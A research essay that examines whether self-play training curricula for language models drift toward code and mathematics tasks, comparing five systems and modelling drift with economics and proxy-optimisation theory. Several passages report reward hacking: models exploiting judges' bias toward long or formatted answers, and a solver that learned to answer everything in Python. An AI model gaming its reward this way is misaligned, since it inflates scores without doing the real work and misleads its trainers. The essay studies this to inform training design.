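# Do Self-Generated Curricula Drift Toward Easily Verified Tasks?

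## The question and the terms it needs

A self-generated curriculum is a stream of training tasks that a language model writes, usually for itself or a copy of itself. The model then attempts the tasks, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Self-generated tasks are attractive because people write good training questions slowly, while a model can write them continuously. Someone or something still has to grade the answers, and grades are most trustworthy where a program can assign them, as in code and arithmetic. The question is whether the need for reliable grading steers training toward such domains and away from work that needs judgment. The answer matters for plans to let AI agents carry out AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, because much of the important work in that field ends in a judgment and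 has no score.

### A loop, and a question it cannot score

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a loop in which one model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input for it. Suppose the program removes repeats from a list and adds up the squares of the remaining numbers, and the input is 3, 1, 3, 2. Python runs the program and records the output, 14. The same model, now as the solver, is given the program and input and has to work out the output. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted one. In other puzzles, the solver has to work out the input or the program instead. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. The model wrote all the puzzles, and the only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

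A puzzle enters training only if its program runs without error, avoids certain packages that could damage the machine, and gives the same output on two runs.

Suppose the same model now proposes the task of deciding which of two given research plans is better. There is no code for Python to run. The model could supply its own answer, but the reward would then measure agreement with the proposer's opinion, and the proposer and the solver are the same model. It could also write a program that contains both plans as text and returns "plan A". That program would pass all three checks, but the solver would get the reward by reading the last line, without weighing the plans. Carrying out both plans and comparing the results might take months, and someone would still have to decide which results mattered more.

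### Verifiers and reward models

A verifier is a mechanical check that an answer is right. In the loop above, it is the Python interpreter; elsewhere it may be a test suite, a proof checker or a match with a reference answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which a verifier determines the reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, whose method changes one part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older method, people compare responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The reward model scores whole responses without needing a reference answer, and its score becomes the reward. RLVR replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise.

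In its usual form, RLVR still relies on people for its questions. These form a fixed set D, in which each question x has a reference answer y\*. Training adjusts the model to maximize the expected reward r(y, y\*) of its answers y over D. A self-generated curriculum replaces D with the questions that the proposer writes and that pass the checks. The verifier still marks the answers, but it now also limits which questions the model can practise on.

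A reward model can score an essay or a research plan as readily as a sum. Designers still prefer verifiers where they have the choice. DeepSeek used both kinds of reward to train the model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It used rules for mathematics with definite answers and for programming problems with test cases, because rules are hard to manipulate, and a reward model for creative writing and other questions with no definite answer. For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it dropped reward models because it had seen that large-scale reinforcement learning leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by means that do not improve the work.

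Training rewards a model for exploiting its judge's mistakes. A human examiner who overrates long answers only gives a few students too much credit, but reinforcement learning grades a model thousands of times and uses the grades to update it, so the model learns to write longer answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models favour surface features such as length, and that models trained against a judge with no reference answer learn to exploit the wrong answers it accepts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), reports that true quality typically rises for a while and then falls as training optimises the learned score further.

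Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, measured how easily a response that looks good can fool such judges. They asked nine models to pick the better response in 150 cases, fifty each in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. Average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, where guessing would give about 0.5. Two purpose-built reward models scored 0.43 and 0.47. When the judges also received a rubric, a list of separate criteria to grade by, accuracy rose to between 0.64 and 0.84. Fifty cases of each kind is a small sample, and because the researchers chose cases that could mislead, the results are weak evidence of how well these judges do on ordinary text. They are still relevant to training, because a model under optimisation pressure tends to find such cases.

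A program can pass every test a verifier runs and still be wrong, and Chen and colleagues expect people or models to game any fixed benchmark eventually. They rank the available signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. The less reliable signals can cover a wider range of tasks, so a designer who wants trustworthy rewards has to accept a narrower set.

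### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

A verifiable task is one for which a verifier exists. An open-ended task, such as writing a short story or choosing between two research plans, has no verifier and many acceptable answers of differing quality. Zhao and colleagues instead use "open-ended" to mean the endless variety of problems that Python can express. Every problem in their loop has a verifier. Whether a task is verifiable depends on the available tools as much as on the subject. For example, a proof written in ordinary prose cannot be checked mechanically until someone translates it into a language that a proof checker accepts.

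In 2024, the alignment researcher Jan Leike drew a related distinction, describing research tasks as lying on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains the two terms. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. It is harder to specify what makes an output good for fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, and reasonable experts may disagree.

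The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. A task is verifiable if its answers can be checked mechanically, and crisp if its criteria are clear. Bowkis and colleagues class recognizing objects in images as fuzzy, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus. But once people have labelled a set of pictures, a program can check a model's answers against the labels, which makes this fuzzy task verifiable.

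Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge, as the bus example shows, since almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus. Good writing is fuzzy too, and Bowkis and colleagues count it among the tasks that people can supervise well, because readers' preferences are reliable enough to train on even though readers cannot state a rule for a good paragraph. They use a separate term, "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", for those on which human judgment is systematically flawed. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "fuzzy" more loosely to mean hard to evaluate, and proposes making grading cheaper, for instance by having engineers grade tasks drawn from work they have just finished. Cheaper grading helps when good judgment is scarce or expensive, but it helps less when the judges themselves are wrong.

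Expense alone rules out human markers in a self-generated loop, even for writing. Zhao and colleagues trained on batches of 384 items, and their larger models were still improving after 200 training steps. That is more than 75,000 items to mark, not counting the repeated attempts that measure how hard each puzzle is. Python marks them at almost no cost, but an open-ended loop of the same size would need either a large staff of readers or a learned judge, with the weaknesses already described.

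### The streetlight effect

In an old joke, a policeman finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight. The man admits that he lost them in the park, but says he is looking here because this is where the light is. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the story back to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. In that version, a man who lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue crawls around Copley Square because the light is better. A similar tale about a missing ring features Nasreddin, a figure of Islamic folklore traditionally placed in the thirteenth century, but O'Toole cautions that such stories have changed over time, and the text he quotes comes from a 1989 collection. In 1964, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the joke to the methodology of the social sciences as "the principle of the drunkard's search". "Streetlight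 effect" is now the common name for the habit of searching only where searching is easiest.

The habit is sometimes sensible. The Universe of Disco's blog post *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) points out that someone who has no idea where the keys fell does well to start under the lamp, provided they are prepared to search the dark alley later. Training on code and mathematics could be a sensible start in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because practice on code might well improve a model at work that no program can check, while searching under the lamp never brings the keys nearer.

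### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who complain that AI training covers only easily verified tasks usually conflate three claims, about design, drift and transfer.

The design claim is that researchers build self-generated curricula mainly where verifiers exist. A count of published systems can test it. Yu and colleagues surveyed studies of self-play, in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents, and found them concentrated in verifiable domains. They connect this with "verifier's law", which the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The law states that how easily AI can learn a task is proportional to how easily someone can check the answers. Wei reasons that anyone who can check solutions can use the check to build a training environment. The law is a rule of thumb drawn from the history of deep learning, and "proportional"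 is not a measurement. The design claim concerns choices that people make before training starts, and it leaves open what a loop does once it is running.

The drift claim is that the mix of tasks moves further toward verifiable ones as training goes on. Testing it requires a record of what the proposer wrote early and late in a run, from a system in which it was free to write other kinds of tasks. *Absolute Zero* cannot provide this record because every task is code and each batch gives equal space to the three kinds of puzzle. A curriculum can also narrow without drifting toward verifiable tasks. Chen and colleagues describe proposers that converge on a small band of problems that happen to satisfy the reward, but this could happen within poetry as easily as within arithmetic.

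The transfer claim is that skill gained on verifiable tasks fails to carry over to open-ended work. Testing it requires open-ended tests before and after training on verifiable tasks alone, because a commercial model that codes and writes well may have learned to write from people's ratings of its writing. Bowkis and colleagues raise this point against the suggestion that reinforcement learning on an ever broader set of mostly verifiable tasks will generalise to everything else. Transfer from one verifiable domain to another also doesn't show whether skill carries over to open-ended work. Training on self-written code puzzles raised the mathematics average of one of Zhao and colleagues' models by 10.9 percentage points, but mathematics problems have checkable answers too.

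*J-Zero* (2026) comes closer, with a comparison that includes R-Zero, a self-play system that rewards the solver for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. That signal does not extend to open-ended tasks. R-Zero raised two base models by about 4.7 and 4.3 points on verifiable benchmarks, and by 3.1 and 2.3 points on open-ended ones, so some of the gain carried over. The ratio deserves little weight, because the comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival system and points on different benchmarks are not necessarily equivalent.

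How much the other claims matter depends on transfer. If skill carried over in full, a curriculum of nothing but code would be an easy way to improve a model's judgment of research plans, and neither the designers' preference for verifiers nor any later drift would do harm. The worry is serious only if transfer is incomplete. If only part of each gain carries over, a model's coding can pull further ahead of its judgment with every round of training, and the gap grows faster as verifiable tasks take up more of the curriculum.

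## Which tasks existing self-play systems can practise

The literature survey by Yu and colleagues found that self-play studies are concentrated in verifiable domains, such as programming and mathematics, rather than unverifiable ones, such as creative writing and the generation of scientific hypotheses. This supports the design claim but does not establish how strong the concentration is. Yu and colleagues do not describe how they searched, list the studies they found or give a rule for borderline cases, so nobody can repeat the count.

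Borderline cases are common. For example, a system may set itself mathematics problems without an answer key. The domain is verifiable because each problem has a right answer that someone could check, but nothing in the training loop checks it. Yu and colleagues call such training "effectively unsupervised". A study of this kind could fall on either side of their chart, depending on whether they sorted studies by subject or by training signal.

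The larger survey by Chen and colleagues documents its method much better, with published search terms and a label for each paper. But it sorts papers by which part of a system improves, so it doesn't provide the missing count. It reports that self-training works where answers are checkable and degrades elsewhere. If that is right, failed attempts on open-ended tasks may never have been published, and published studies would be concentrated on checkable tasks even if researchers had tried both kinds equally often.

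A self-play system's design is better evidence of which tasks it can practise. Most systems have a validity filter, a rule that decides which proposed tasks may enter training. Many also have a learnability reward, which is highest when the proposer writes tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time. If every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails, reinforcement learning can't learn from it, because no attempt is better than the others. The filter excludes a task immediately, while the reward changes what the proposer writes over many updates.

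### Absolute Zero: programs that run twice the same way

The three kinds of puzzle in Zhao and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* are deduction, where the solver supplies the output; abduction, where it supplies the input; and induction, where it supplies the program. In abduction tasks, any input that gives the right output when Python runs the program is correct. If the program from the earlier example returned 14, the solver could answer either 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1. In induction tasks, the solver writes a program from a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and Python tests the program on the other half.

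The proposer does not choose among these types, because its instructions specify which one to produce. If a proposal fails the validity filter, it counts as badly formatted and the proposer loses a full point. An essay question would fail the first check because it contains no code for Python to run.

The filter also removes some programs that run without errors. A simulation that rolls dice, for example, usually fails because two runs must give the same result. Zhao and colleagues set this limit to keep the verifier simple, and they describe random programs as a promising addition. Ordinary prose appears only in the description attached to an induction task. The filter does not constrain that description, and the solver gets no reward for writing well.

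The learnability reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts at a proposed task. If the solver's average success rate is s, the proposer receives 1 − s, or nothing when s is 0 or 1. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875 and a task solved seven times earns 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks that are almost impossible for the solver, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Every valid task joins the stock of training puzzles whatever its reward, so the reward does not directly affect which tasks are admitted.

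### R-Zero: answers that partly agree

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without an external check. They start with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and train them in turn. The solver answers each proposed question ten times. Its most common answer becomes the reference answer, and the share of answers that match it, p, stands in for the success rate. The proposer's reward is

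1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the same batch, with a floor of zero. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do.

After updating the proposer, Huang and colleagues draw 8,000 questions from it and keep those for which |p − ½| ≤ 0.25. With ten answers per question, this means that three to seven must agree.

When an essay prompt goes through the same steps, the solver's ten essays will all differ, so each matches only itself and p is 0.1. The reward before the penalty is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. A sum on which nine of the ten answers agree also earns 0.2, and a sum on which all ten agree earns nothing, so the reward does not single out essays. The filter removes the essay prompt because its p is 0.4 away from ½, well outside the band. Any minimum p above 0.1 would exclude it. A minimum of 0.1 would let it in, along with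 every question so confusing that the solver gave ten different answers.

R-Zero's filter is partly meant to remove confused questions. Huang and colleagues treat low agreement as a sign that a question is ambiguous or badly posed, or that its majority answer is unreliable. When they removed the filter, one model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.15 to 26.69. But the filter uses only the pattern of votes, which is the same for a good essay prompt as for a garbled algebra problem, so it can't separate open-ended tasks from faulty ones.

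The filter excludes free-form answers, but it can admit questions of judgment. The earlier question of which of two research plans is better could pass if the only permitted answers were A and B. One answer would then get at least five of the ten votes. Splits of 5–5, 6–4 and 7–3 all pass, and an even split earns the full reward. But the reference answer is only the one the solver gave more often, so training would reinforce the model's opinion without any outside check. Mathematics has a milder form of the same weakness. Measured against answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the majority answers were right 79% of the time in the first round of training and 63% in the third.

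The question about research plans doesn't arise for R-Zero, because its prompt tells the proposer to write competition mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues chose mathematics for convenience, since its answers are objective enough for a majority vote to replace an external check. They acknowledge that the method is still difficult to apply to creative writing and dialogue.

Two related systems are stricter. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) fixes the topic with a single prompt, such as three-digit arithmetic or algebra word problems. Its proposer gets no reward when all the solver's answers differ, so the essay prompt would receive 0 instead of 0.2. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps R-Zero's reward and a band of acceptable agreement, and adds a rule that the most common answer must outnumber the second most common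 by a set ratio. The rule is meant to remove questions whose majority answer might change if the solver tried again. It would also remove the research-plan question when the vote splits evenly, which is the case R-Zero rewards most.

### Propose, Solve, Verify: specifications that a proof can meet

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced tests with proofs because a faulty program can pass its tests. The proposer writes formal specifications, which state in logic what inputs a program must handle and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in Rust and any proof steps needed to verify it. Verus, a tool that checks proofs about a subset of Rust, accepts the program only if it meets the specification for every permitted input.

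The validity filter is a version of Verus that ignores the program and checks whether the specification is well formed. It accepted 47.7% of distinct proposals. Keeping the rest would not have corrupted training, since no program can satisfy a malformed specification, but it would have roughly doubled the computation for the solver's attempts. Checking the solutions mattered far more. When Wilf and colleagues trained on all solutions, including those Verus rejected, the success rate per attempt on one set of problems fell from 65.6% to 31.8%.

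A task can enter this loop only if the proposer can specify in logic what counts as a correct answer. This allows tasks such as "return the list in ascending order" but excludes ones such as "make this function easier to read". A well-formed specification may still fail to capture what was wanted. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only sorted output. Verus also rejects some correct programs because it cannot complete the proof, so Wilf and colleagues train on accepted solutions and do not penalise rejected ones.

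The researchers steer difficulty without a learnability reward. The proposer's weights stay fixed, and its prompt shows twelve earlier specifications, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the solver succeeded. The prompt then asks for a new specification at a stated level. This controls difficulty only loosely. Specifications requested as easy had an average pass rate of 0.55, compared with 0.36 for those requested as hard. The loop also starts from problems that people wrote, and the examples in the prompt influence how varied the proposals are. When the examples were drawn once from the starting problems, 29.3% of proposals were distinct, compared with 45.3% when the researchers kept refreshing the examples.

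### SPICE: any subject, but a short answer

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) widened the range of subjects by taking the answers from documents. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question and an answer drawn from it. The solver, which is the same model, has to answer without seeing the passage. Half of the 20,000 documents are mathematical, and the other half are meant for general reasoning and include material from the humanities and social sciences.

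Liu and colleagues present this as a way past the verification bottleneck that had confined earlier work to domains like mathematics and code. It covers many more subjects, but the answer still has to be short enough for a program to match. The answer may be one of four options, a number, a mathematical expression, or a phrase of one to three words, such as "Newton" or "gradient descent". The proposer could use a passage on the causes of a war to generate a question about who signed the peace treaty, but not one that requires an essay weighing the causes. It could generate a multiple-choice question about which cause mattered most, but the reward would measure agreement with the passage, or with the proposer's reading of it.

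The validity filter checks only that the question has the right format and that a program can parse it. The proposer is instructed to test its own question, but no separate check confirms that the answer follows from the passage or that the passage is true. Using documents makes invented answers less likely but does not rule them out.

The learnability reward in SPICE, like R-Zero's, peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. It equals exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v is the variance of the solver's right-or-wrong scores. Over eight attempts, v reaches its maximum of 0.25 when four succeed. Liu and colleagues compared this formula with the ones from R-Zero and Absolute Zero, using the same 4-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 44.9 with their formula and 43.6 with R-Zero's. They also report an average of 40.7 with Absolute Zero's formula, but the scores on all eleven benchmarks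 are identical to those they give for the complete Absolute Zero system. That comparison may therefore reflect the difference between code puzzles and documents rather than the difference between rewards.

The choice of documents made a larger difference. With the general documents alone, the model averaged 44.4 on mathematics and 37.0 on general reasoning, compared with 53.4 and 29.8 with the mathematical documents alone. The researchers made this choice before training began, and it accounts for the gap of about seven points in general reasoning.

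### Language Self-Play: no answer to match

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the requirement for a matching answer. One model writes instructions and responds to them, and a reward model scores the responses. There is no validity filter. The proposer's instructions included a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms approach student projects, a request for a submarine that can reach 100 metres on one scuba tank, and a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

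The basic version rewards the proposer with the negative of the solver's average score. This encourages hard requests, but it rewards impossible ones just as much, and the solver's replies about the submarine and the programming language both include warnings that the task may be impossible. A learnability reward would discourage such requests, but it is calculated from a success rate, and responses to open-ended tasks don't simply succeed or fail. A low score from a reward model could mean that the task is difficult, that the response is poor, or that the reward model is biased against the topic.

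In some experiments, the exchanges degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even where code clearly didn't help. Kuba and colleagues then added a second score to the rewards of both roles. A frozen copy of the original model marks each exchange out of seven, with points for a clear instruction and a useful, well-organised response. An unclear request still enters training but gives the proposer a smaller reward.

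With that addition and a better reward model, the trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with its starting point on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Two identical models would each win about a third, with the rest tied. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts reached 40.9%. Self-play can therefore produce gains without a verifier, although GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and a learned judge may share some of the reward model's preferences. Kuba and colleagues accept that, without verifiable rewards, the quality of the reward model's judgment limits how far the method can go. More recent systems in this direction include *G-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero*, which adds a judge to the proposer and solver.

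| System | Who proposes | What checks the answer | What the design excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues | The model in training | Python | Everything except code puzzles; programs that crash, use banned packages or vary between runs |
| R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues | A second copy of the base model, trained separately | A vote among ten of the solver's own answers | Everything except mathematics, through the prompt; questions on which fewer than three or more than seven answers agree |
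| Propose, Solve, Verify, by Wilf and colleagues | A model with fixed weights, shown examples labelled by difficulty | Verus, a proof checker for Rust | Tasks without a formal specification; correct programs that Verus cannot prove |
| SPICE, by Liu and colleagues | The model in training, with a document to read | A match with an answer taken from the document | Questions that need more than an option letter, a number, an expression or a few words |
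| Language Self-Play, by Kuba and colleagues | The model in training | A reward model and a score from the original model | Nothing outright; unclear requests earn less |

### How much is fixed before training starts

In *Absolute Zero*, *R-Zero* and *Propose, Solve, Verify*, the share of open-ended tasks starts at zero and cannot change. Their concentration on code or mathematics comes entirely from their designers' choices, and nothing the proposer learns can change it.

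The designers limit the tasks through both the prompt and the filter, and only the prompt is easy to change. If R-Zero's prompt asked for essay topics, the proposer could produce 8,000 of them, but the filter would discard nearly all. Absolute Zero would also reject them because they contain no program to run. To practise essay writing, either system would need a different way of grading answers.

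SPICE fixes the balance of subjects almost as firmly. It samples documents uniformly, allows up to 1,024 attempts to generate a valid question from each, and then trains the solver on one question per document. Even if the proposer produced valid questions more easily from algebra documents than from history documents, the curriculum would shift toward algebra only when every attempt on a history document failed. The proposer still determines what to ask about each document, so its questions might shift toward dates and quantities and away from interpretation.

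Only in Language Self-Play could the proposer move freely between requests with checkable answers and requests without them. R-Zero, SPICE and Propose, Solve, Verify therefore offer little more evidence on the drift claim than Absolute Zero does, however long they run. Language Self-Play also shows that designers can do without verifiers, although doing so exposed the loop to the kind of gaming that produced answers in Python. Because the five systems were chosen for their differences, they cannot show how common each design is, and the survey by Yu and colleagues does not give a reliable proportion. The five systems do show that a curriculum can consist entirely of code or mathematics without having drifted there.

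## The theoretical case for drift, and when it fails

Because only Language Self-Play let its proposer choose freely among kinds of tasks, most of the case for drift is theoretical. If verifiable tasks pass the validity filter more often, they earn rewards more often, and reinforcement learning should make the proposer write more of them. A small calculation shows how large this effect could be and what it depends on.

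### A model with two families of tasks

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. A proposer writes tasks from two families, A (verifiable) and B (open-ended), and begins with equal numbers of each. The validity filter accepts 90% of A tasks and 30% of B tasks. The proposer receives an average reward of 0.5 for an accepted task and nothing for a rejected one. The average reward for writing a task is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in family A and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in family B.

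The filter skews the training data toward A tasks before the proposer has learned anything. Of 100 proposals, 45 A tasks and 15 B tasks survive, so A tasks make up 75% of the solver's training data. If the proposer kept writing equal numbers of each, the share would stay at 75%.

Drift begins when rewards change what the proposer writes. Suppose that each round of training multiplies each family's share of the proposals by e raised to the family's average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The log-odds of A, ln(share of A / share of B), then rise by 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 a round. They start at 0 and reach 3 after ten rounds, when A makes up about 95% of proposals and, after filtering, about 98% of the training data. After thirty rounds, a batch of 8,000 proposals would contain about one B task. If the proposer stopped writing B tasks, rewards could not bring them back, because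 training reinforces only what the model has produced.

The updating rule has a basis in theory. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) models image generators that learn from their own outputs after users have picked the ones they like. A user sees K images and picks one, with odds that grow exponentially with its reward. When K is very large, each round of retraining multiplies an image's probability by e raised to its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The paper proves that repeated rounds concentrate the generator on the highest-reward images it could produce at the start.

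Applied to tasks, this rule produces less drift than the calculation above because it adjusts each task by its own reward, not its family's average. Suppose every accepted task earns 0.5. The proposer learns which tasks in each family the filter rejects and gradually stops proposing them. The remaining tasks all earn the same reward, so A's share of proposals rises to 75% and stops. A proposer that learns only that A tasks earn more on average would keep moving toward 100% A. Which outcome is more realistic depends on why the filter rejects open-ended tasks. A proposer can learn to avoid unclear wording, but if the filter rejects a task because it has no checkable answer, the proposer can pass only by writing a different kind of task.

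Family A's share can rise even though the reward formula doesn't include the family. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived an equation for how common a trait becomes when training does not target it. For a fixed property of the output, such as belonging to family A, the change in its frequency over one training step equals the covariance between the property and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simulation with an adjustable correlation between trait and quality, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong suggestions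 swayed the model.

A steady log-odds increase of 0.30 a round probably overstates the speed of drift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how behaviours spread under GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. A behaviour's log-odds change at a rate proportional to π(1 − π), where π is its current share, so the change is fastest at an even split and slows as one behaviour takes over. If the first round still moves the log-odds by 0.30, A reaches about 89% after ten rounds instead of 95%.

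GRPO also limits where drift can occur, because it compares responses to the same prompt. Two kinds of task compete only if one prompt can produce both. If a proposer receives separate prompts for code tasks and essay tasks, higher rewards for code tasks don't train it to favor them over essay tasks, although it might still respond to an essay prompt with a code task labeled as an essay task.

### What stops or reverses the drift

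In the model, verifiability affects drift only through acceptance rates and rewards. Proposals shift toward the family with the higher expected reward per proposed task, so changing these values can reverse the result. Suppose a lenient judge replaces the strict filter for B, accepts 90% of B tasks and gives the accepted ones an average reward of 0.6. The expected reward for proposing a B task is then 0.54, compared with 0.45 for an A task. The log-odds move 0.09 a round toward B, which makes up about 71% of proposals after ten rounds.

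Such a judge is plausible, because reward models tend to overrate long or well-formatted text. But drift toward open-ended tasks would not necessarily improve the solver's judgment, since the solver might instead get more practice at producing text that a lenient judge overrates.

Generous rewards alone would not reverse the drift. If the filter still accepted only 30% of B tasks and each accepted task earned the maximum reward of 1, writing a B task would earn 0.30 on average, less than A's 0.45. At the maximum reward, B would need an acceptance rate above 45% to overtake A.

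Rewards can also shift as the solver learns, because a learnability reward shrinks once the solver gets nearly everything right. If the average reward for accepted A tasks fell below one sixth, writing an A task would earn less than 0.15 on average, and the proposer would start returning to B. This would happen only if the proposer ran short of harder A tasks, which may take a long time in code or mathematics.

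*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) builds a similar effect into its method for choosing among existing training problems. It treats the choice among categories such as mathematics, coding and planning as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. Each category c has a running value Q, which the system updates from its latest reward r:

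Q_{t+1}(c) = α r_t(c) + (1 − α) Q_t(c)

The constant α sets how much weight the latest reward gets. If a category stops producing rewards, its value gradually falls, so an early lead may not last.

Designers can stop drift between families by fixing a quota of accepted tasks for each. Fixing equal numbers of proposals instead would still produce training data that is 75% A. To collect 90 accepted tasks from each family, the proposer would have to write 100 A tasks and 300 B tasks. Even with a quota on accepted tasks, the B tasks could become steadily easier to grade without their number falling.

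A weaker measure is to mix in a fixed set of tasks every round. If half the proposals always came from an even mix and the other half followed the updating rule, A would settle at about 57%. Ferbach and colleagues proved a related result for their generators. If enough of each round's data comes from a fixed reference source, the model stays within a bounded distance of that source, while its average reward still rises above the starting level.

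They also tested the effect on a generator of small images in ten classes, such as aeroplanes. The reward was a classifier's confidence in the label it assigned, so it did not favour any class by design. The classes became increasingly unequal when the generator learned only from its selected outputs, but stayed roughly equal when the researchers mixed in real images. Images are not training tasks, but the experiment shows that selection can unbalance categories even when the reward is not designed to favour any of them, and that a fixed supply of outside data can prevent this.

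### Paying for measured work

Economists have studied a similar problem in incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the basic skills that tests measure and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In their model, the teacher divides effort between a measured activity, teaching basic skills (t₁), and an unmeasured one, teaching higher-order thinking (t₂). The employer sees only a noisy test score, x = t₁ + ε, and pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of x. If the teacher does some of both, the best rate for the employer is

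α = (V₁ − V₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

V₁ and V₂ are what a little more of each activity is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly the teacher's cost of extra effort on each activity rises, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the test scores. The important term is C₁₂, which describes how effort on one activity changes the cost of extra effort on the other. It is positive when the two compete for the same hours, which lowers the best rate, and negative when work on one makes the other easier, which raises the best rate.

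For example, if the teacher is indifferent to risk and both activities are worth 1, the formula becomes α = 1 − C₁₂/C₂₂. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the employer should pay half of what the measured work is worth. If it is −0.5, the employer should pay one and a half times what the measured work is worth, because the bonus also encourages the unmeasured work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that paying no bonus is sometimes best. In their example, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to the homeowner without the unmeasured qualities. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the builder's attention to it. The proof assumes that the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee.

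*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems with people who write contracts, because both must turn their goals into terms they can implement. The comparison is useful for self-generated curricula, but a language model has no aversion to effort or risk. The scarce resources are instead computation and places in the training batch. A designer also cannot copy the fixed fee, because reinforcement learning needs rewards that vary.

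Some of the other remedies carry over better. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers should put the most easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other. They also treat restrictions on what workers may do as a substitute for bonuses when performance is hard to measure. The nearest equivalents in a training loop are a separate proposer for each task family and quotas on the tasks each one proposes.

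### Goals that leave something out

In the teaching model, the employer knows about the unmeasured activity and can lower the bonus to protect it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system that keeps optimising an incomplete goal that nobody adjusts. The world has L attributes, and people want more of each. Limited resources prevent all of them from increasing at once, and each has a minimum value. The system's goal, called a proxy, counts only some of the attributes.

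Their first theorem is that if an optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the system could lower one of those attributes a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the proxy, and get a better score.

How much harm this does depends on how low the unmeasured attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Optimising the proxy from the best outcome would raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce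 the others to zero. The proxy would rise from 10 to 14.1, while overall value would fall from 20 to 14.1.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. At least one omitted attribute must also have a sufficiently low floor. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually lowers overall value to any given level, whichever attributes the proxy counts. Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee.

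The first theorem matches the worry about drift, because a loop that rewards only verifiable tasks should push the share of open-ended tasks to its minimum. The second theorem is harder to apply, because that share cannot fall below zero and a model that never practises open-ended tasks may keep whatever ability it had. The loss could be unlimited only if training on verifiable tasks kept damaging that ability.

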